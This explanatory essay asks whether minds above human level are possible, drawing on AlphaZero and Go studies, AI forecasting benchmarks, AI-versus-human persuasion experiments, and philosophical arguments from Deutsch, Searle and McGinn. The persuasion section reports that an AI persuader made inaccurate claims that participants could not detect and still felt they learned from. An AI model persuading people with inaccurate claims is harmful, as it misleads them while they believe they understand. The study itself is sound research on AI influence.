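- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For a useful concept, it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
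- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns in human games and then from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The rest aren't necessarily beyond human understanding, because the students in the first filter were programs, and many of the rejected candidates may not have been useful concepts.

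The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

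| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

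Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, so the result is less certain than it looks. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, although players at that level do so anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, but the experiment included such a comparison only for the programs.

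If the gains are real, the grandmasters learned something that nobody has fully put into words. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts. The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood why particular plans worked, but it is less clear whether they grasped what AlphaZero's positions had in common.

### Go after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, and other superhuman programs followed within two years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the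 player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, by about 0.6 percentage points per move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the improvement adds up to roughly 18 percentage points per game.

Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any previous game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved too.

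Several results suggest that memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet the improvement continued up to about move 50.

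The study can't prove that AI caused the change, but the sudden rise after decades of little progress makes it likely. Using KataGo to judge play may exaggerate the improvement if players copied its style along with its strengths. Players may also have memorised general patterns, such as a good response to a common corner position, and adapted them. That would still be a kind of learning, since they had to recognise when a pattern applied.

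### From a closed game to general intelligence

People mostly learned plans and judgements from superhuman play, such as when to give up a queen or which unfamiliar moves to try. They didn't learn the longest tablebase wins or how to calculate like an engine, which can examine millions of positions per second. The players remained far weaker than the programs even after their lessons.

Chess is strong evidence that the best people at something need not be near its ceiling. Players had studied the modern game for about 500 years, with rich rewards for the winners, and were still hundreds of Elo points below what was possible. But chess has a ceiling because its rules fix every legal move and result. Hutter points out that the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and that a scale of intelligence there may have no upper bound. He also notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer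 that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

Chess was also an unusually easy subject to learn from a machine. The grandmasters already knew the rules, the goal and thousands of typical positions, and AlphaZero's ideas often combined familiar themes in new ways. The grandmasters could also test an idea by playing it out, whereas a new idea in economics or medicine could take years to test. Schut and colleagues suggest that new concepts in other fields might require new language before anyone could teach them.

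However, the experiment made learning harder than it needed to be, because the grandmasters had limited time and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against it to see how it replies. A machine with general intelligence could also work out what a student had misunderstood, which AlphaZero wasn't built to do.

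## Forecasting and persuasion, where people were said to be near the limit

Chess players couldn't tell how far they were from perfect play until programs overtook them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think chess is a misleading guide to most other work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

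Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving in general. But they think forecasting and persuasion by their nature limit how well anyone can do them, and that experts have almost reached that limit.

### The argument from irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that machines far outperform people only where some human limitation greatly hurts performance. In chess that limitation is speed, but they think fast calculation matters that much in few real-world tasks. Many tasks also have a high irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. If trained people already make few mistakes beyond that, a machine can do only slightly better.

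The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, shows how irreducible error works. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a forecaster says exactly that. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If she loses, it is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. The average is

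(0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21

No other forecast has a better average. For an event with a true chance p, a forecast f scores on average

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, only slightly worse than a perfect forecaster would, but the ten-point mistake could be expensive for someone betting on the election.

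The "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a better poll is equally likely to show that the candidate's chance is 95% or that it is 45%. Without the poll, 70% is the right forecast. With it, the average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. A forecaster with the poll and one without it would both be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they say, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is near the limit.

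Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit can move. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there was no reason to expect their forecasting to be near the best possible. In a September 2025 reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they never meant a biological limit. Better polling and training improve forecasts, and AI-assisted research might too. But they think forecasting requires only fairly simple calculations, so a trained team with simple tools can make nearly full use of the available data.

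Even if there is a limit, the claim that experts are near it needs evidence. An AI that only matched experts wouldn't count against the claim, since we would expect that if both had reached the same limit. The claim would be wrong if AI clearly beat expert teams that had the same information and simple tools.

The reply also counts people's use of AI as part of human ability. This makes the claim harder to test, because someone with access to the best AI forecaster can copy its answers and never do worse. The original wording, which refers to "simple automated tools", is easier to prove wrong.

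### AI catches up with expert forecasters

The claim concerns trained forecasters because ordinary ones have plenty of room to improve. Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

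*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in four successive quarterly comparisons by the forecasting site Metaculus, although one of the leads was small enough to be due to chance. In the last comparison, covering the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points on the site's scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

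These scores can't show how close the superforecasters were to the limit. A perfect forecaster would also score about 0.081 if every event on the list had a 91% chance of happening. But if a researcher who was thorough enough could have worked out nearly all the answers in advance, a perfect forecaster would score close to zero.

The models caught up slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often cover one-off events that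 take more judgement. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on these, though not by enough to rule out chance.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects that constantly improving machines are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

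Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, suspects that some entrants use live prices instead of doing their own analysis. It also notes that the benchmark leaves out superforecasters' teamwork, which is important to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

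On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal edition of the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest, for the first time, the Hindustan Times reports. The field numbered in the hundreds. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. This is better evidence than a comparison with old forecasts, but it is one tournament, and the humans weren't a team of selected experts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such successes as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

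Some developers also report profits from prediction markets. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and because so many people bet there, a return that high is partly luck. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the cup, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June.

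The machines' main advantage seems to be speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. A large enough team of people could do all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed matters little in forecasting because the calculations are simple, but finding the relevant facts can take a long time.

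AI still seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AIs had probably not yet caught up with top superforecasters.

### How much room is left above the experts

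AI has only recently caught up with human forecasters, so the question is whether it will surpass them. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander is too quick to extrapolate from recent progress. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. If much more effort and intelligence improve predictions so little, the remaining error may be mostly chance.

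Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that sport is unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch games with predictable results. The best forecasts in the sports data beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professionals on Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, beat it by 0.13.

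Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. On a scale where a perfect record would score about 100, professional forecasters score 35, the best AI scores 30, and he puts Samotsvety, a leading team of forecasters, at 40 to 50. He makes three rough estimates of the maximum score, each by taking the size of a gap from elsewhere and adding it to the best human performance. To show what the scores would mean, he imagines an event that is going to happen but that a prediction market gives a 50% chance, and asks what chance the best possible AI would give it on average.

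| Gap that Alexander borrows | Maximum score | Forecast when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best possible play | 85 | 62% |

Each of these estimates adds something to the best human score, so none could have put the maximum at the human level. They show what various amounts of improvement would be worth, but they aren't evidence that improvement is possible. Alexander presents them as guesswork. Forecasting certainly has a limit, since nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but nobody has calculated where that limit lies for elections or wars.

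### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They released the first version of the paper in June and later added a follow-up survey.

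In the first three experiments, people in an online study rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

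The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
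|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by roughly 13 points, about 50% more than the uncoached debaters did. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. The last row comes from a separate analysis, in which coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

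The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI with only four or five claims per conversation, going by the increase the researchers report.

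In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

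Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all the conversations took place in text between strangers. Canvassers might do better in person, and people might listen more to a friend or their own doctor.

### Persuasion against self-interest

The experiments barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. People risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and the donation test put at most £1 at stake. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They called the cost small and noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. That objection applies even more strongly to £1. Their September 2025 reply to Alexander came before these experiments, so it doesn't address them.

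A better test could offer participants two payments and have a persuader argue for the smaller one. With large sums, this would be close to running a scam, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

The results do count against the broader idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion. If the debaters had been near the limit for a 14-minute text chat, the AI couldn't have beaten them by so much. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their claim was about teams with simple tools. The debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. Several debaters with prepared paragraphs might have matched the AI's output, but the experiments didn't test this.

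*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. This is premature. AI has matched expert forecasters on some kinds of question, which is consistent with the essay's prediction. It has also surpassed experts at persuasion, but on an easier task than the one the essay describes. Much of AI's advantage in both cases comes from handling more information in less time, so these results are better evidence of a gap in speed than of a gap in quality.

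### Persuading people and being understood by them

An AI that can persuade people hasn't necessarily helped them understand anything. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They were hardly more likely to suspect the persuader of lying when it made more inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to feeling they had learned a lot. Many participants seem to have relied on the AI while believing they understood what it told them. A very intelligent mind could persuade people in the same way without making its reasons any clearer to them.

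Forecasting systems can give reasons that people can follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave an answer of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would use a nasal spray every day to prevent a mild illness. A reader can follow each reason and still not see why the answer is 7% rather than 3% or 15%. Waiting until 2040 won't settle this, because a single outcome is compatible with all three. Checking the system requires comparing many of its forecasts with what happened, and so far its record consists mostly of questions with much earlier deadlines.

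## A person running a superior mind's program with pencil and paper

AI systems caught up with expert forecasters and overtook expert persuaders largely through speed. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks any mind above ours would have a similar kind of advantage. A machine or an alien might think much faster than people and remember far more, but he thinks it could never understand something that a person in principle could not.

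His argument relies partly on the fact that a person can, in principle, run any computer program by hand. Suppose a superior mind is a program, and someone prints it out. A person with the printout, a pencil, and unlimited paper and time could carry out every step and write down exactly the answers the superior mind would have given.

### How one machine can imitate every other

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing analysed computing by imagining a clerk who looks at one symbol at a time and follows a short table of rules. Here is a table for a clerk who starts at the right-hand end of a row of 0s and 1s:

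- If the digit is 1, change it to 0 and move one place left.
- If the digit is 0, change it to 1 and stop.
- If there is no digit, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, the clerk changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, which gives 1100. In binary, 1011 is 11 and 1100 is 12. The rules add one to any number, but she can follow them without knowing they have anything to do with numbers.

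Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. It needs a coded copy of the other machine's rules, and its own rules are instructions for looking those up and applying them. DragonGod claimed this universality for the human mind, and a machine needs few rules to have it. In 1962, Marvin Minsky designed a universal machine with only 28 rules. A person can follow 28 rules, so with enough paper and time she can carry out any computation that a computer can.

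Today's AI programs would be tedious but not difficult to run with pencil and paper. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them billions of times, and turns the results back into text, with no step harder than school arithmetic.

The thought experiment assumes that the superior mind is a program an ordinary computer could run. Nobody has proved this, but Fox's argument that physics seems to allow no stronger kind of computer supports it.

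### One second of thought by hand

Suppose the mind performs 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a human brain. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thinking.

| Time spent calculating without a break | Amount of the mind's thinking completed |
|---|---|
| An 80-year life | 2.5 millionths of a second |
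| 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species | a hundredth of a second |
| 32 million years | 1 second |
| 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe | about 7 minutes |

At 50 steps to a page, the paper for one second of thought would make a stack about five times the distance to the moon. A clerk who made one mistake every 10,000 steps would make 100 billion in all, and she would have to repeat much of the work to catch them. If all 8 billion people on Earth could split the steps evenly, they could finish that one second of thought in about a day and a half.

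### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch made his case in a 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes its main passages. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he divides his argument into one part about hardware and another about software. It has roughly five premises:

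1. A human brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can extend their speed and memory to match those of any other being, by using computers or by adding hardware to the brain.
3. No other mind has hardware that can do more than a universal computer. If love or mathematical insight needs a special part of the brain, an artificial part that sent the same signals could replace it.
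4. The ability to create explanations arrives in a single jump, and humans have made it.
5. A mind that has made the jump can come to understand anything that any other mind can explain.

Deutsch calls people universal explainers. If they are, no mind can understand something that people can't in principle understand, and superior minds could differ from us only in speed and memory.

This is the strongest argument that intelligence levels off at a threshold people have already crossed, because it explains why there would be no higher level. It doesn't imply that people can solve every problem. Deutsch accepts that some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that almost all mathematical statements are undecidable, meaning that no method can settle them. He says that if a law of physics contained a function nobody could calculate, people could still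 write down the law and study the function's properties.

Commenters on the forum post dispute the premises about hardware. One points out that a universal machine needs infinite memory and must be completely reprogrammable. Nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so some built-in structure might limit human thought forever. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That reply is enough for the thought experiment, because the paper supplies the memory and the printout supplies the program. The built-in structure of the clerk's brain doesn't matter as long as she can follow the rules.

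But universality requires so little that it proves little about understanding. Minsky's 28-entry table and a laptop with enough storage are both universal, but neither understands quantum theory. Deutsch's conclusion therefore depends on the premises about explanation.

### Did humans make a single jump?

Deutsch tentatively assumes that the abilities that set humans apart arrived together in a single jump, because he knows of no good argument that they could have arrived separately.

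Patel's counterexample is a cat that climbs onto a counter and leaps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to have formed a theory about the handle and tested it. If a cat has a limited form of creativity, ours might be limited too, with a higher limit. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, and that the program would lead another cat to do the same thing. He adds that cats can't tell stories or form explanations. He is probably right that cats and people differ greatly, but that doesn't show that nothing lies above people.

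In a national survey, 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Patel also asks whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, except for those with brain damage. He thinks the others lack the cultural background or the wish to learn, as an English speaker may never want to know Mandarin enough to study it. Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that brains differ from birth. Deutsch answers that twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads adults to treat them alike. This is possible, but he can't name the trait. Still, the twin data don't refute him, because inherited differences in speed and memory would fit his theory.

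His remarks about apes help clarify what he means by "in principle". He guesses that an ape could have a fully human mind if someone transferred the program from a human brain, which would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons. By that standard, a chimpanzee can in principle understand quantum theory, even though no teacher could explain it to a chimpanzee as it is now. People might be able to understand a superior mind in the same weak sense, but its ideas would still be unintelligible to them unless someone rebuilt their brains.

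Deutsch defends the last premise by arguing that the alternative is a bad explanation. He writes that believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Such a belief could be used to excuse any failure to understand. He asks for a reason why a particular thing is beyond us, such as mathematicians' proofs that certain statements are undecidable.

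He is right that "it is beyond us" doesn't explain a puzzle. But the claim that human understanding has limits is a claim about brains, so it doesn't have to explain one. It is like the claim that dogs can't learn algebra, which doesn't imply that algebra is supernatural.

### Running a program without understanding it

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which Chinese readers take for a native speaker's replies. He has no idea what any of it means. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

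Many of Searle's critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not know what any character meant.

Both sides of the Chinese room debate agree that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and this alone weakens the pencil-and-paper argument. If we replace the rulebook with a superior mind's program, a clerk working through it by hand can produce the mind's answers without understanding them. Careful work lets her confirm what the program's answer is, but she still has to trust the mind that the answer is true.

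A commenter on the forum post gives the example of the Ackermann function. Its definition takes three short lines, but its values grow very quickly, from 61 for A(3,3) to a number with 19,729 digits for A(4,2). With unlimited paper and time, the commenter could probably calculate A(5,5), but he doubts that he would understand the result in any useful sense. However, mathematicians can prove, without calculating any values, that the rules always lead to an answer, so a person can understand something about a computation that nobody could finish.

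Searle's Chinese room shows that being able to run every program is no reason to think that people can understand everything. It doesn't refute Deutsch, because he treats creating explanations as something more than computing.

The clerk could also write a question of her own, feed it to the program, and ask for the reasoning in smaller and smaller steps. She would get explanations this way, although each reply would take hundreds of millions of years to work out by hand. Deutsch and his opponents disagree about whether she could eventually understand them, and universality doesn't settle the question.

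### A superintelligence at one step per second

J. Storrs Hall, in a post for the Foresight Institute, uses Searle's room to ask whether intelligence has an upper bound when speed is fixed. In his version, the program is a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to think better. The man in the room turns the instruction cards at a constant rate, however many new ones the program adds.

Hall counts speed as part of intelligence, as people ordinarily do. He divides a system's intelligence by its operations per second to measure how much intelligence it gets from each operation. He argues that this quantity must have an upper bound, because otherwise a good enough program would let a man turning cards in a room think at least as fast as anyone outside it.

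Suppose the program improves until it needs fewer and fewer operations to do what a person does in a second:

| Operations needed for one second of human thought | Time the man would take |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 32 million years |
| 10^12 | 32,000 years |
| 10^9 | 32 years |
| 10^6 | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 | 1 second |

The last row is impossible. People can take in two or three words in a second, and the man needs at least one step to read each character. So there must be a ceiling, set by logic, on what a program can achieve with a given number of steps. But Hall's argument doesn't show where the ceiling lies between the first row and the last. The best possible program might need nearly as many operations as a brain does, or a trillion times fewer.

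The unlimited supply of cards also means that counting only the man's steps leaves out most of the work and material needed to produce an answer. If each card can send him to any of ten others, 60 steps can lead him to any of 10^60 cards, each with a brilliant answer already written on it. At one step per second, he could reply within a minute. But that many cards would need far more atoms than the Earth contains, and someone would have had to work out the answers in advance.

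### When slowness can't be cured

The clerk would eventually reach the superior mind's results. Is a difference of 32 million years for every second therefore "only" speed?

This is a speed gap by definition, but the definition allows the slower mind as much time as it needs. A real clerk would die after reproducing 2.5 millionths of a second of the superior mind's thought. Others could take over from her, but each would see only a tiny fragment of the calculation, and nobody would have the whole thought in mind. If the superior mind were choosing a move in a negotiation, the other side would have been extinct for millions of years by the time the clerks finished. For anyone who has to deal with such a mind, a speed gap this large is as serious as a gap in quality.

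Deutsch's remedy is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. But a separate computer would only run the program for the clerk and print the answer in a second, and she would understand no more than before. For her to understand more, the added hardware would have to become part of her own thinking.

One commenter on the forum post accepts that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain until it felt like part of him, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain what it knew. As a kindergartner, he could have learned the individual steps of Boolean logic, but without any idea why he was making them. He also couldn't have understood what group theory, a branch of algebra, has to do with semiconductors. He eventually learned these things by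 growing up and going to school, but it isn't clear that an adult can grow in a similar way without new hardware.

### Minds that can't form the concept

Some philosophers think that people can never understand certain truths. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as electrons, which are real even though monkeys can't think about them.

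McGinn's clearest example is an imaginary mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours does, so that all its ideas are copies of what it has perceived. Such a mind could never think about atoms, because it has never perceived one. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would never find out, even though nothing in the world is mysterious in itself.

This mind could pass the pencil-and-paper test by working through a printout of a physicist's mind. Given enough time, it could write out a correct lecture on atoms, symbol by symbol, without ever acquiring the concept of an atom. Universality and cognitive closure are therefore compatible, so people may be able to run any program without being able to form every concept.

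McGinn believes that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he sees only two ways to look for that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain teaches us more about matter in space, and he thinks those findings can always be explained without mentioning consciousness.

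He also borrows Thomas Nagel's point that people can't know what it is like to perceive by echo, as bats do. In his argument, a complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. We can't form the concept of those experiences, which we would need to understand the theory, so the theory must be beyond us. The weak step is the assumption that an explanation has to convey what the experience is like. A theory that explained which brains have which experiences, and why, might leave that out and still be worth having.

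Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn offers an intuition rather than an argument, and that this intuition fits badly with intellectual history. McGinn himself gives the example of John Locke, who thought that the true science of matter would always be beyond us and that we could never learn what makes things solid. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong about physics. People stuck on a problem may be unable to tell whether it is permanently closed to them or just unsolved.

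### Problems, mysteries and spiders

McGinn took the idea of closure from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they will never solve. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one that requires turning at every prime-numbered fork.

Chomsky adds that our limits have the same source as our abilities. A child learns to speak quickly because her mind is ready for certain kinds of grammar and not for others. A mind with no built-in structure would have no limits of this kind, but it would also learn almost nothing. This is a good reason to expect biases in human thought, but a weaker reason to expect permanent barriers. Evolution didn't prepare people for quantum mechanics, yet they learned to calculate with it. Physicists still disagree about what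 it means, though, so they may be using it without fully understanding it.

Fodor, whom Mark Walker quotes in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, argues that every account of how minds get concepts includes some inborn restriction on which concepts they can have. If so, there are "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor points out that people accept this without hesitation for every other species, and that nobody would take seriously a proof that spiders must be able to understand the true science.

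Fodor was less certain about consciousness in "Too hard for our kind of mind?", his 1991 review of McGinn's work in the *London Review of Books*. He wrote that pessimists point to a long history of failure, and optimists to problems that seemed hopeless until somebody had a good idea. He thought nobody had yet had one about consciousness.

Fodor also raised a doubt that resembles Deutsch's complaint about the supernatural. He argued that the only kind of explanation we know anything about is explanation for us, and asked how having no explanation of consciousness differs from having one that only God can understand.

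People could check a superior mind's results without following its explanation. If it could predict which patients would be aware under anaesthetic, and was right whenever doctors found a way to test its predictions, people would have evidence that it understood something they didn't.

### What language adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a critic of McGinn, thought the comparison with animals was misleading because animals have no language. A monkey isn't puzzled by what an electron is, because it doesn't understand the question, let alone the answer. People can at least state the questions that baffle them. Dennett thought language had changed the human mind so much that the burden of proof falls on those who say it is closed the way animal minds are.

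He also used Chomsky's and Fodor's own work against them. They had stressed that a person who knows a language can understand an endless number of sentences, so he asked why a person couldn't understand a solution that can be written in sentences.

One answer to Dennett is that a reader can understand every sentence of an explanation without understanding the explanation. For example, someone can accept each line of a long proof and have no idea why the theorem is true. The other answer is McGinn's imaginary mind, which can state a question but can't grasp its answer. Dennett's reply weakens the argument from rats and monkeys, but it doesn't show that language has removed every limit on what people can understand.

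*The end of science?* (2020) extends the argument to other aids. People think with the help of instruments, writing, computers and each other, and they can combine these in endless ways. Anyone who calls a question a mystery should therefore show that no possible combination would bring us closer to an answer. Nobody could do that, because nobody can list all the combinations. But being unable to rule out a solution doesn't mean that one is within reach. The clerk with her pencil is one of these combinations, and she brings us closer to an answer without helping us follow it.

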